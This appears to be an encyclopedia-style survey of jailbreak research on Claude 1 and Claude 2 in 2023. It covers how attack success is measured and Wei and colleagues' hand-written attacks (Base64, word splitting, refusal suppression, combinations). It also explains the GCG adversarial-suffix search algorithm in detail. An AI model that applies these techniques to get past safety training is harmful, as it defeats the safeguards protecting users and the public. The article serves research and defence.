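# Jailbreak and adversarial-attack robustness of Claude models in 2023

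## Claude 1 and Claude 2, and how resistance to jailbreaks is measured

Claude is a family of large language models, programs that write text by predicting it one small piece at a time. The American company Anthropic sells it as a chatbot and as a component for other companies' software. Anthropic and its competitors train their models to refuse some requests, such as those for help with weapons or fraud. A jailbreak is an input designed to make a model comply with a request it was trained to refuse.

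In 2023 several research groups built jailbreaks and tested them on the first two generations of Claude. They usually ran the same attacks on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, on Google's PaLM-2 or Gemini, and on models that anyone could download, such as Meta's Llama 2 and the related academic model Vicuna. Claude 2 resisted most of the published attacks better than its competitors, though a few attacks succeeded against it almost every time. Claude 1's results are harder to interpret, partly because different studies used that name for different models.

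### The models and what Anthropic claimed for them

Anthropic launched Claude on 14 March 2023 in two versions. *Introducing Claude* (Anthropic, 2023) describes Claude as the high-performance model and Claude Instant as a lighter, cheaper and much faster one. The safety claim at launch came from early customers, who had told Anthropic that Claude was "much less likely to produce harmful outputs". Claude v1.3 followed on 18 April. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) quotes Anthropic's unquantified description of it as "safer and less susceptible to adversarial attacks".

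In May, Anthropic enlarged Claude's context window, the amount of text the model can take in at once, from 9,000 tokens to 100,000 (*Introducing 100K Context Windows*, 2023). A token is a word or a piece of a word, and 100,000 tokens is about 75,000 words.

Claude 2 came out on 11 July, with the same 100,000-token limit, a public chat website, claude.ai, and the first figures on safety. Anthropic's *Claude 2* (2023) describes an internal red-teaming evaluation, in which a developer attacks its own system to find faults. The company sent a large set of harmful prompts to its models, scored the replies with an automated test and regularly checked the results by hand. Claude 2 was "2x better at giving harmless responses" than Claude 1.3. This presumably means half as many harmful replies, since a model that already handles most prompts harmlessly can't double its rate of harmless replies. Without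 a starting rate, it could be a fall from 20% to 10% or from 2% to 1%.

The Claude 2 model card, the technical document that Anthropic published with the model, included a more specific test. According to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s Claude 2 Is a Faster, Kinder, More Constricted Version*, Anthropic gave the model 328 harmful prompts, including some common jailbreaks from the internet, and judged four of the replies (1.2%) harmful. That rate is low, but the prompts mixed plain requests with jailbreaks, so the rate for jailbreaks alone could be higher. Developers also have the best chance to train against jailbreaks that are already circulating online. A model can also lower its rate by refusing more requests of every kind. Gizmodo's reporters found that Claude 2 wouldn't write a poem.

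Anthropic conceded in the model's announcement that no model is immune to jailbreaks, and the company's president, Daniela Amodei, told Fast Company that "if you attack it all day, you can probably jailbreak it".

Anthropic released Claude Instant 1.2 on 9 August 2023. Its announcement, *Releasing Claude Instant 1.2* (2023), calls the model "more resistant to jailbreaks", based on an automated red-teaming evaluation. Neowin's *Anthropic launches Claude Instant 1.2 which hallucinates less than other models* reports that it had the best score of any Claude model in that test, which would put the small, cheap model ahead of Claude 2.

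Claude 2.1 followed in November. The programmer Simon Willison (2023), in *22nd November 2023*, noted its 200,000-token window and its new support for system prompts, which are standing instructions that a developer places before the conversation. Anthropic's *Claude 2.1 Model Card Appendix* says that the model was not a new base model and was similar to Claude 2 in most respects. Anthropic had trained Claude 2 to handle 200,000 tokens but at first let customers use only half of that. The appendix reports tests of honesty and of recall from long documents, but no jailbreak tests.

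### Which Claude each study attacked

Researchers outside the company used these names loosely. Wei and colleagues tested v1.3, the full-sized model. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) tested Claude Instant and called it Claude 1. In *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries*, Chao, Robey and colleagues (2023) did the same with Claude Instant 1.2, so their "Claude-1" is newer than the original Claude 2. Their "Claude-2" is Claude 2.1, at least in the July 2024 revision. The first version, from October 2023, predates Claude 2.1.

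| Study | Name in the study | Model tested | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wei and colleagues | Claude v1.3 | Claude v1.3 | April 2023 |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 1 | Claude Instant | March 2023 |
| Zou and colleagues | Claude 2 | Claude 2 | July 2023 |
| Chao and colleagues (revised) | Claude-1 | Claude Instant 1.2 | August 2023 |
| Chao and colleagues (revised) | Claude-2 | Claude 2.1 | November 2023 |

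Jailbreak robustness can differ greatly between minor versions of a model. Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, tested Claude 2.0 and 2.1, along with models from the later Claude 3 generation. One of their attacks had a 100% success rate on Claude 2.0 in its best setting and 0% on Claude 2.1 in every setting, although Anthropic had described the two models as much alike.

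### The vocabulary of attacks

A harmless example shows what these percentages count. Suppose a company trains a tutoring program never to give pupils the answers to arithmetic problems. A pupil asks for 17 × 24 and the program refuses. The pupil then types the same question backwards, and the program replies "408". The reversed question is a jailbreak. In Wei and colleagues' more formal definition, an attacker who wants a reply to a forbidden prompt P sends a modified prompt P′ instead, and succeeds if the model's reply to P′ is an on-topic answer to P.

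If the pupil tries the trick on 100 sums and gets answers to 30, the attack success rate is 30%. It is the percentage of harmful requests for which an attack obtains a compliant answer. The judge decides which answers count as compliant. A judge can be a person who reads the replies, a program that searches them for stock phrases of refusal, or another language model with grading instructions. Chao and colleagues write the judge as a function that takes a prompt and a reply and returns 1 for a jailbreak and 0 for anything else. For n requests, with prompts P₁ to Pₙ and replies R₁ to Rₙ, the rate is then

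ASR = (100 / n) × [Judge(P₁, R₁) + … + Judge(Pₙ, Rₙ)].

Wei and colleagues labelled each reply by hand as a refusal, a successful attack or "unclear". They used "unclear" when the model misunderstood the question or strayed from it. Their example is a model that explains how to make a bath bomb when asked how to make a bomb.

Attacks differ in how much access they need. In a white-box attack, the attacker uses the model's weights, which are the numbers learned in training, and its gradients, which show how small changes to the input would shift the output. In a black-box attack, the attacker only sends text and reads the replies. Anthropic kept Claude's weights private, so outsiders could not run white-box attacks on it.

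They could, however, attempt a transfer attack, which means building the attack on one model (the source) and trying it unchanged on another (the target). In the school example, the pupil would work out a trick at home on a free tutor and try it in class the next day.

In an adaptive attack, the attacker chooses or adjusts the method for the particular target or request. Trying several methods until one works also counts. For example, a pupil might type a sum backwards, then in French, then as a riddle, and stop at the first version that gets an answer.

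### Why rates from different studies don't compare

The choice of judge alone can nearly halve a measured success rate. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 100 pairs of prompts and replies, took the majority vote as the truth, and tested six automatic judges on the same pairs. GPT-4 labeled 16% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks and missed 7% of the real ones. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, labeled only 7% of the failed attacks as jailbreaks but missed 47% of the real ones.

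Those figures are enough to work out the success rate each judge would have reported. The paper puts the share of real jailbreaks at roughly half, and the published error rates fit a split of 43 jailbreaks and 57 failures. GPT-4 would then have correctly flagged 40 of the 43 jailbreaks and wrongly flagged 9 of the 57 failures, for a success rate of 49%. Llama Guard would have correctly flagged 23 and wrongly flagged 4, for a rate of 27%. The human experts would have reported 43% for the same replies.

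A judge can also look more accurate than it is. Zou and colleagues' rule-based program would have given 49% too, because the 7 jailbreaks it missed partly offset the 13 replies it wrongly counted as jailbreaks. Chao and colleagues chose Llama Guard for their main experiments because they preferred an undercount to calling harmless replies jailbreaks, and because anyone can rerun an open judge. That choice probably lowers every rate in their comparison.

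The requests also differ. Wei and colleagues developed their attacks using 32 prompts, including all 16 examples of harmful prompts from OpenAI's GPT-4 report and 16 adapted from Anthropic's red-teaming data. Jailbreaks should be difficult on these prompts, because the developers had used such examples in safety training. The group then tested its best attacks on 317 more prompts that GPT-4 had generated, after removing any that GPT-4 or Claude v1.3 would answer without a jailbreak. Chao and colleagues used 100 requests in ten categories, from physical harm to disinformation. Any attack will have a higher success rate on a set with many mild requests than on one about nerve gas.

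Measured success rates also depend on the number of tries allowed. If one attempt has a 5% chance of working, and attempts are independent, then 90 attempts have a chance of 1 − 0.95⁹⁰, or about 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, because some requests fail every time, but more tries still raise the chance of success. Chao and colleagues allowed up to 90 queries per request (30 parallel conversations of three rounds each). Wei and colleagues mostly report one reply per attack and request, but their "adaptive" figure counts a request as broken if any one of 28 attacks succeeded. Zou and colleagues report both an average over their attack prompts and a figure that counts a success whenever at least one prompt worked. Andriushchenko and colleagues report rates from 2% to 100% for a single attack on Claude 2.0, depending on how often they restarted it and whether they sent the text as one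 message or split it in two.

Test results also depend on how researchers access the model. A developer interface (API) lets them control settings that a chat website fixes, and the website's operator can add checks around the model. Wei and colleagues used the API and set the temperature, which governs how random the replies are, to zero. They collected all their Claude data between 2 and 6 May 2023 because Anthropic could update the model behind the interface at any time. Chao and colleagues cut replies off at 150 tokens, roughly a hundred words, so their judge scored only the beginning of longer answers.

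Comparisons between models within one study are much more reliable, since the requests, the judge and the budget stay the same. They still aren't perfectly even. For instance, Wei and colleagues gave the GPT models OpenAI's suggested system prompt, while Claude v1.3 had no place for one.

### Whether the jailbroken answers were any good

A tutor that replies "398" to the reversed question has still broken its rule, and most studies would count the attack as a success. Wei and colleagues did not score replies for quality or accuracy, though they say jailbroken replies often looked informative and accurate to them. That impression is weak evidence, because only a specialist can tell whether instructions for a weapon would work, and even a specialist would not know how much better the same model might have done without its safety training.

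Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, avoided both difficulties by making Meta's Llama 3.1 models refuse harmless questions with known answers, using either a system prompt or further training. The questions were mainly 1,000 multiple-choice questions on biosecurity and 1,000 grade-school maths problems. The researchers then tried eight kinds of jailbreak on the models and checked whether the answers were correct.

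For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, the researchers relied on the refusals Anthropic had already trained into it. They rewrote maths problems, replacing things like apples with bombs or drug shipments, and Haiku refused 93% of them. To make sure the odd wording didn't stop the model from solving the problems, they also rewrote each one with unicorns and potions, and kept only those it could solve in that form.

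The "jailbreak tax" is the share of the original accuracy that the attack destroys:

tax = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / accuracy before,

where "accuracy after" leaves out the refusals. It can be enormous. The 70-billion-parameter Llama model normally solved 94% of the grade-school problems. Under PAIR, the attack by Chao and colleagues in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, the tax reached 91%, which leaves an accuracy of about 8%. The highest figure in the study was 92%. Many-shot jailbreaking, which fills the prompt with example dialogues for the model to imitate, cost the Llama models little accuracy.

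A simple instruction telling the Llama model to ignore its ban restored its answers with no loss of accuracy, so refusal training had not erased the knowledge. Accuracy fell because some attacks altered the question or disrupted the model's reasoning. In one case, the benign problem given to Haiku was about a worker's cargo earnings, and the correct answer was 20 kilograms. Haiku refused the version about smuggling. After a many-shot attack, it explained its working in detail but applied the worker's raises to the wrong shipments and answered 7.

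Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between an attack's success rate, meaning how often it got a reply, and how much it reduced the accuracy of the replies. PAIR and a related attack, TAP, got answers from Haiku in over 99% of cases, while accuracy across the attacks fell by up to 26%. The drop was no smaller for larger Llama models, and it was not consistently larger for harder maths problems.

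These measurements come from later models, and nobody ran the same test on Claude 1 or Claude 2. Sums are also a stricter test than a threatening letter, because one mistake makes the answer wrong, while a letter can still work with many errors. The paper cites an earlier study of AI agents that found little loss of ability, though that study tried only one jailbreak. A success rate from 2023 is therefore best read as the share of requests on which Claude stopped refusing. It doesn't show how useful the responses were. Anthropic has since moved toward grading the harm as well, publishing a draft framework in 2026 that ranks jailbreaks by severity.

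## Jailbreaks written by hand: role play, encoding and combinations

Ordinary users came up with many early jailbreaks and shared them on social media and the site jailbreakchat.com. Many used role play. The best known, DAN, gives the model long instructions for playing a character of that name who ignores the rules. Other users disguised the request, for instance by writing it in Morse code.

Wei and colleagues tested 30 methods of this kind on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3. To explain why jailbreaks work, they proposed two weaknesses in safety training and designed new attacks around each one. Whether an attack succeeds is therefore also evidence for or against the explanation behind it.

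### How the test worked

One of the 30 methods was a control that sent the request unchanged. Four were role-play prompts chosen on 13 April 2023 from the top of jailbreakchat.com's two rankings. The researchers built most of the others, including three combinations of simpler tricks and several versions altered for comparison. One method rewrote the system prompt, so it could not run on Claude v1.3.

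The researchers first tried every method on the 32 requests taken from the developers' own red-teaming, along with one harmless question. They then ran the three most successful attacks on the 317 requests they had held out while designing the attacks. They labelled about 5,500 replies by hand, since many were encoded or contained encoding errors. Each request in the smaller set accounts for about three percentage points, so small differences between attacks on that set mean little.

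### Competing objectives

Developers train a chatbot to predict text, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. Wei and colleagues call it "competing objectives" when a prompt puts these aims in conflict.

Their simplest example is prefix injection, which tells the model to begin its reply with a particular cheerful phrase of agreement. The model complies because the instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalizes refusing harmless instructions. In ordinary text a refusal almost never follows such an opening, so the model's training to predict text favors continuing with an answer.

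To test whether the agreeable wording mattered, the researchers replaced it with "Hello!" The success rate on GPT-4 fell from 22% to 6%, or from seven of the 32 requests to two. Claude refused all 32 requests with either opening, so this test can't show whether the explanation holds for Claude.

A second attack, refusal suppression, gives the model a list of rules against apologies, disclaimers and words that are common in refusals. It succeeded on 25% of requests with GPT-4 and 16% with Claude. Plain requests without the rules got harmful answers 3% of the time from GPT-4 and never from Claude, so the rules clearly had an effect on both models. When the researchers inverted the rules to encourage apologies and disclaimers, both rates fell to zero, though this isn't a neutral comparison because the inverted rules push the model toward refusing.

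Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the quantity that developers maximize in training. Their example is InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model whose methods GPT-4 builds on. In words, its objective is

training score = reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (skill at predicting ordinary text).

The reward reflects what human raters prefer, including safe replies. The other two terms keep the model close to what it was before this stage of training, and the coefficients β and γ set how strongly they do so. Using a bigger model or more data does not remove the trade-off. The argument is plausible, but the researchers had no access to the weights or training data of GPT-4 or Claude and say they could confirm their hypotheses only indirectly.

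### Mismatched generalization

A model's general training covers far more kinds of text than its safety training, so the model can have abilities in areas where it was never trained to refuse. Wei and colleagues call this "mismatched generalization".

Their main example uses Base64, a standard way of writing data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Large models probably learn Base64 from the web, but their safety training is unlikely to include harmful requests written in it. When the researchers encoded the requests and asked for encoded replies, the attack succeeded on 34% of the requests with GPT-4 and 38% with Claude.

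The ablations support the theory less well than the headline figure does. With an encoded request and a reply in ordinary text, the success rate was 9% on GPT-4 and 0% on Claude. With an ordinary request and an encoded reply, it was 6% and 3%. Wei and colleagues conclude that encoding the input matters more than encoding the output, but on GPT-4 the difference is three successful requests against two, and on Claude encoding the output did better by one request. It is safer to conclude that the attack needs both the request and the reply to be encoded.

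When only the input was encoded in Base64, Claude could read it well enough to answer the harmless question, and it refused 31 of the 32 harmful requests. So its safety training extended to encoded requests when Claude replied in plain text. Wei and colleagues suggest that the beginning of a model's own reply helps steer it toward a refusal, and that encoding the reply weakens this effect.

Encoding attacks also require a model that can read the code. The role-play prompt AIM succeeded against GPT-3.5 Turbo 97% of the time, but the model mostly couldn't read Base64, and 91% of its replies to the full Base64 attack were "unclear". Wei and colleagues take this as a sign that some weaknesses appear only as models become more capable.

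A jailbreak's low success rate isn't always a sign of safety. Claude gave harmful replies to only 3% of requests in ROT13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet, but 91% of its replies were unclear. One of the tested models, asked in ROT13 for websites selling unlicensed guns, recommended sites for unlicensed fonts.

### GPT-4 and Claude v1.3 side by side

The table gives the share of the 32 requests on which each attack succeeded.

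| Attack | Principle | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Request sent unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| AIM | Role play as an immoral character | 75% | 0% |
| Wikipedia | Asks for an encyclopedia article on the topic | 38% | 0% |
| Distractors | Buries the request among harmless ones | 44% | 47% |
| Base64 | Encodes both request and reply | 34% | 38% |
| Word splitting | Breaks sensitive words into pieces | 34% | 59% |
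| Best combination | Base64 with several other tricks | 94% | 84% |
| Adaptive attack | Counts a success if any of 28 attacks worked | 100% | 100% |

Claude's resistance was fairly broad. Twelve of the 28 attacks got no harmful reply from it, compared with two for GPT-4. Besides three of the four role-play prompts, the twelve include prefix injection, both versions of the Wikipedia attack, and leetspeak, which swaps letters for similar-looking numbers and symbols. (They also include the "Hello!" and inverted-rules prompts, which the researchers expected to be weak.)

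Yet six attacks worked better on Claude than on GPT-4, including two of the three combinations. Word splitting had the largest gap. The distractor attack, which hides the harmful question in a plain English essay about flowers, succeeded on Claude nearly half the time, so Claude's weaknesses were not limited to code.

The combinations were far more effective than their parts. On Claude, Base64 alone succeeded on 38% of requests, refusal suppression on 16% and prefix injection on none. If each had worked independently, at least one would have succeeded on about 47% of requests:

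1 − (1 − 0.375) × (1 − 0.156) × (1 − 0) ≈ 0.47.

A prompt combining all three tricks succeeded on 66% of requests, and further rules about writing style raised that to 84%. The tricks seem to have strengthened each other on Claude, perhaps because Claude would write an agreeable opening in encoded text that it refused to write in English. They showed no such effect on GPT-4, where the same calculation predicts 62% and the combined prompt achieved 56%.

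Results on the 317 held-out requests were similar. AIM succeeded on 86% of them with GPT-4 and on none with Claude, which puts its true success rate against Claude on similar requests below about 1%. But the best combination for each model succeeded on 93% with GPT-4 and 89% with Claude. Claude's immunity to AIM made no practical difference against attackers willing to try more than one prompt, since trying all three leading attacks would have succeeded on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

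In a much smaller test, the researchers used two prompts asking for personal information that the models might have memorized. GPT-4 revealed some without a jailbreak, while Claude revealed it only when attacked, in ten of the 28 attacks.

### What Claude was refusing in the role-play prompts

Wei and colleagues write that every role-play attack had a 0% success rate on Claude, and point to evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role play. But in their results, one role-play prompt worked on three of the 32 requests (9%). It asks the model to act as if in a "developer mode" and to write a rant about the request before answering it.

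GPT-4 answered the harmless question, whose answer is "unicorn", inside all four of the role-play prompts from jailbreakchat.com, but Claude refused it inside AIM and a similar prompt called Evil Confidant. Claude seems to have rejected those two prompts whatever question they contained, so its perfect score against AIM doesn't show that it could recognize a harmful request behind the role play.

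Claude answered the harmless question in both developer-mode prompts. In the version without the rant, it then refused all 32 harmful requests. However, each prompt was tested with only one harmless question, and a few dozen would have shown much better how often Claude refused harmless role play.

A different judge might also have lowered the success rates for both models. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tested 37 jailbreaks, some from Wei and colleagues, on GPT-4o, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3.1. They gave a refusal zero and scored other replies on how specific and convincing they were. Most of the jailbreaks scored poorly, usually well below the success rates in the papers that introduced them. The researchers found, as Nikolić and colleagues later did, that jailbreaks tend to lower the quality of a model's answers.

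### The argument against patching

Wei and colleagues use Claude as their main example of why training against particular attacks is insufficient. Anthropic had apparently trained Claude to resist role play, but other simple attacks still worked on every request. Wei and colleagues expect the problem to grow, because each new ability a model gains gives attackers another way to phrase a request. Attackers can also combine methods, which makes the problem worse because a developer can't train against every combination.

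They therefore call for "safety-capability parity", meaning that safety mechanisms should be as sophisticated as the model they protect. A separate filter that can't read Base64 can't flag a harmful request written in it, and human reviewers have the same difficulty with disguised text. Attackers can also use models to help disguise their requests. In the word-splitting attack, GPT-4 chose which words to break up, and when the researchers asked Claude to disguise a request, it sometimes chose Base64 without being told to.

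The Claude results support only part of this theory. They show that training against role play did not protect the model from codes and distractors, which are very different attacks. A harder test of it is whether training against one code also protects against another.

### Later tests with codes and rewording

*GPT-4 Is Too Smart To Be Safe* (2023) describes conversations in which both requests and replies were in cipher, with a few harmful examples at the start to encourage similar replies. When requests about crime were written as ASCII codes (the numbers computers use for letters), 68% of GPT-4's replies were unsafe. Claude 2 could read the codes, since 96% of its replies made sense, but none of its replies were unsafe.

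In another version, the prompt mentions a cipher but everything is in plain English. The unsafe rate was 71% for GPT-4 and 6% for Claude 2. Since this prompt mostly works by giving the model a role to play, Claude 2 seems to have kept its predecessor's resistance to role play.

Wei and colleagues sent their preliminary results to Anthropic before publishing them, so the company may have trained Claude 2 to refuse encoded harmful requests. Whatever the reason, Claude 2 refused such requests even though they were in an unusual kind of text that it could read. Mismatched generalization predicts that safety training will tend to fail on such text.

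That protection did not cover every disguise. The attack in *ArtPrompt* (2024) replaces the sensitive word in a request with a picture of the word made of keyboard characters. With a free choice of lettering styles, it succeeded on 52% of 50 requests with Claude 2 and 32% with GPT-4. A reply counted as a success only if GPT-4, acting as judge, gave it the highest harmfulness score. In the same study, Claude 2 refused every request set inside layers of fiction, so the difference between role play and disguise lasted into the next generation.

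Claude 2 was worse than GPT-4 at reading these pictures, identifying 11% of single characters against GPT-4's 25%. The researchers' explanation is that a model can guess the missing word from the rest of the sentence, without the word being there to trigger a refusal. This doesn't fit well with the idea that better reading makes a model more vulnerable.

Evidence from later Claude models is closer to what Wei and colleagues predicted. In *Endless Jailbreaks with Bijection Learning*, Huang, Li and Tang (2024) tried 11 encodings from earlier research on Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and counted a request as a success if any of the encodings worked. They had no successes on a set of 50 requests. On a broader set of 320, the success rates were 28% for Opus and 21% for Sonnet.

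The researchers then made up new codes at random and taught them to the model within the prompt. These succeeded on 94% of the 50 requests with both models, and on 78% and 86% of the larger set. The researchers made several attempts at each request, but on the smaller set they needed no more than nine, compared with 11 for older codes. Unlike the Claude v1.3 tests, these compared old and new codes on the same models, and protection against familiar codes carried over poorly to unfamiliar ones.

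Safety training can also fail on changes much more ordinary than a made-up code. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) reworded harmful requests as questions about how people did such things in the past. With 20 attempts per request, the success rate rose from 1% to 88% on GPT-4o and from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Under a stricter judge, Claude's rate was 25%. Future-tense rewordings worked for 5% of requests on Claude and 61% on GPT-4o.

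The researchers easily closed this gap by training GPT-3.5 Turbo further on a mixture in which 5% of the examples were refusals of past-tense requests. The attack's success rate fell from 74% to zero, but over-refusal, the refusal of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, rose from 3% to 22%. A mixture with 2% refusals kept over-refusal at 6%, but the attack still worked on 24% of requests. Developers can therefore close a gap they know about, but each patch may make the model less useful.

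### The 2026 study of combined attacks

In *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026) set out to test mismatched generalization directly. They used gpt-oss-20b, a small OpenAI model that anyone can download. OpenAI had trained it to reason about safety and to put a developer's instructions above a user's.

Their attack combines three familiar tricks: a table contrasting good and bad answers, an expert role for the model to play, and a demand that it rate its own confidence. The success rate was 14.3% with the table alone and 71.4% with all three. They argue that safety training teaches a model to resist each trick separately, and that combining them overloads the reasoning that normally leads to a refusal.

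This is weak support for Wei and colleagues. The researchers prepared 70 prompts in seven categories, but the published rates are shares of the categories, so the increase from 14.3% to 71.4% is an increase from one category to five. The researchers also give no results for the expert role or the confidence rating alone, so they haven't shown that the model could resist each trick separately. Adding the expert role to the other two tricks didn't raise the count, which was already five.

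The result doesn't show that mismatched generalization is the cause either. A request for a table and a confidence score might equally work by giving the model more harmless instructions to follow, which would be a case of competing objectives. Wei and colleagues' 2023 tests of combinations are better evidence because they include hand-labelled results for the separate parts and 317 held-out requests.

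*Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) studies a related question with a cleaner design. It compares models trained to imitate a safe teacher with models trained to imitate an unsafe one, using a simulated drone-steering task and an office task for a language model. The models copied both kinds of teacher about equally well on the training tasks, but safe behavior carried over to new tasks considerably less well than unsafe behavior. The experiments involve no jailbreaks, but they suggest that safe behavior can be harder to extend to new situations even when a model has learned it properly.

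### Whether safety has to match capability

Some later defenses follow the parity idea closely. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) describes teaching the o1 model the text of the company's safety rules and training it to reason about them before replying. In the published example, a user sends a request in ROT13 and tells the model not to print the decoded message. The model decodes it privately, recognizes the trick and refuses. Wei and colleagues had used ROT13 as their example of an ability that future models might gain and attackers might exploit, but here it helped the model refuse.

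OpenAI also reports that this training generalizes well to unfamiliar situations, but outside tests are less encouraging. Andriushchenko and Flammarion's past-tense attack succeeded on 78% of requests with o1-preview, although many of the answers were less specific than those of other models. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains (2026)* tests similar training on small open models, using the automated rewording attack PAIR. The training reduced the attack's success rate from 68% to 18% on a model with 7 billion parameters, but only from 88% to 68% on one with 1 billion.

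*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) also provides good evidence that a weaker system can protect a stronger one. The researchers used a separate input filter, a program that checks each request before the main model answers it. They took one successful example of each of six kinds of jailbreak, had a language model write many variations, and trained the filter on those. Attack success fell by 99.6% on the same kinds of jailbreak and by 93.6% on altered versions that the filter hadn't seen, such as requests in Morse code when the training examples had used two other codes.

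The filter was an 8-billion-parameter model, and GPT-4o was one of the three models it protected. Refusals of harmless requests hardly increased. This counts against the strong form of the parity claim and the idea that patches never generalize. But the researchers, some of whom worked at Anthropic, chose the altered attacks themselves. An attacker who could keep probing the updated filter might do better.

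In *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) tested more than 600 pairings in which one language model tried to jailbreak another with the kinds of argument a human might use. The attacks succeeded far less often once the target was more capable than the attacker. A more capable model may therefore be harder to persuade, even though it is easier to jailbreak with an obscure code.

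### Teaching safety earlier

Wei and colleagues thought that fully resolving competing objectives might mean building in human values from the start of training instead of leaving safety until last, as is usual. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports a later attempt at a version of this, which teaches a model safety and reasoning together in an extra stage between general training and the final stages. On three small Qwen models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, average attack success fell by 72% to 81% compared with the base models. General ability also improved, and most of the safety gain survived later training without safety examples.

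Base models are easy to improve on, and attacks still succeed roughly a fifth to a quarter as often as before. But safety improved along with general ability, which suggests that the two aims conflict less than Wei and colleagues feared.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) offers similar evidence for models that carry out tasks with software tools. All 19 of the open models the researchers tested scored poorly on safety in these tasks, even though developers had already given such models safety training for ordinary conversation. When the researchers then added their own safety training, its effects lasted through later training in helpfulness. At least in this setting, the failure to generalize seems to be the harder of the two problems to fix.

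## Adversarial suffixes found on open models and tried on Claude

On 27 July 2023, sixteen days after Claude 2 came out, *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* introduced a program that finds jailbreaks automatically. Wei and colleagues' attacks had relied on people to think of tricks. The program's algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), searches for an adversarial suffix, a string that makes the model comply when added to the end of a request. Most suffixes look like gibberish, mixing word fragments, code and punctuation.

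Because GCG needs a model's gradients, the researchers ran it on open models and used the suffixes in transfer attacks on closed ones. They hadn't originally planned to attack closed models. According to Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Discover New Vulnerability in Large Language Models*, the team had already broken Meta's open chatbot when one member, Zifan Wang, decided to try the attack on ChatGPT, and they were surprised that it worked.

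### Aiming for an agreeable opening

GCG searches for a suffix that makes the model likely to open its reply by agreeing to the request and repeating it, rather than one that produces a particular harmful answer. Wang's *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned LLMs* uses the mild request "Insult me", with the target opening "Sure, here is an insult". A model that starts this way usually goes on to supply the rest. Wei and colleagues' prefix injection relies on the same tendency but, unlike GCG, asks for the opening in plain words.

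Zou and colleagues explain that they chose a whole sentence repeating the request as the target because the repetition keeps the reply on topic. The single word "Sure" would be too loose, since a suffix that told the model to forget the request and tell a joke would also make "Sure" likely. A complete harmful answer would be too specific, since most requests have many possible answers and a suffix built for one request would be useless for the next.

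The program scores each suffix with a loss, and a lower loss is better for the attacker. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the target opening:

loss = −log p(opening | request + suffix).

The probability of the opening is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each calculated as if the model had already written the ones before it. Suppose each word of "Sure, here is an insult" is one token. A model trained to refuse might give "Sure" a probability of 0.001 and, with "Sure" in place, give each of the other four words 0.5. The opening has a probability of 0.001 × 0.5⁴, or about 0.00006, and its loss (using natural logarithms) is 9.7. If a change to the suffix raises the probability of "Sure" to 0.01, the loss falls to 7.4.

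### Finding a better token

The suffix starts as 20 exclamation marks, each one token, and GCG changes one token at each step. Vicuna and Llama 2 have a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, so each step has about 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps. Testing them all would mean running the model about 640,000 times per step.

The program uses gradients to avoid testing every swap. It represents each position in the suffix as a list of 32,000 numbers, with a one for the current token and a zero for every other token. The gradient gives a slope for each number, which is how quickly the loss would change if the program mixed in a little of that token. One calculation gives the slopes for all 640,000 swaps.

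A swap replaces a whole token, and the slope is only a rough guide to the effect of such a large change. GCG therefore uses the slopes to shortlist swaps, then tests a sample of them exactly.

In a hypothetical example, the vocabulary has five tokens, and one position holds an exclamation mark, with a loss of 9.7. The slopes are −4 for "red", −3 for "please", +1 for "seven" and +2 for "the". A negative slope predicts a lower loss, so "red" and "please" go on the shortlist. The program then runs the model on each and finds that "red" raises the loss to 10.1, while "please" lowers it to 7.4. It keeps "please", even though "red" had the more negative slope.

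With the researchers' settings, each step of the real search goes as follows:

1. Calculate the slopes for all 640,000 swaps.
2. Shortlist the 256 most promising tokens at each of the 20 positions, which makes 5,120 swaps.
3. Pick 512 of these at random and run the model on each to find its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest loss and start again.

Over 500 steps, the program tests 256,000 swaps. Testing every possible swap at every step would take 320 million tests. Both numbers are tiny compared with the number of possible suffixes of this length, which is about 10⁹⁰ (32,000²⁰). The search can still succeed because many different suffixes work, and it only has to find one.

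Very little of this was new. AutoPrompt, a 2020 method, also uses gradients to make a shortlist of swaps and then tests them, but it considers swaps only at one position picked in advance, while GCG compares swaps at all 20. Kolter (2023), one of the researchers, describes GCG in the talk *Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* as about the simplest possible way to use gradients for this purpose. He adds that the team had tried more elaborate methods and none had worked much better.

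### One suffix for many requests and models

An attacker who needed a new suffix for each request would have to repeat the search every time. Zou and colleagues avoided this by training one suffix on 25 requests together. The program adds up the losses,

total loss = loss₁ + loss₂ + … + loss₂₅,

and makes the swap with the lowest total. It also adds up the gradients, after limiting the size of each so that no single request dominates. The search begins with one request and brings in another only when the suffix works on all the current ones. The researchers found that this gave better results than starting with all 25.

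They used the same method to train a suffix on several models at once, adding the models' losses together. The models need to share a vocabulary, because otherwise their gradients would refer to different tokens. Vicuna and Guanaco, two open chatbots derived from Meta's LLaMA, share one.

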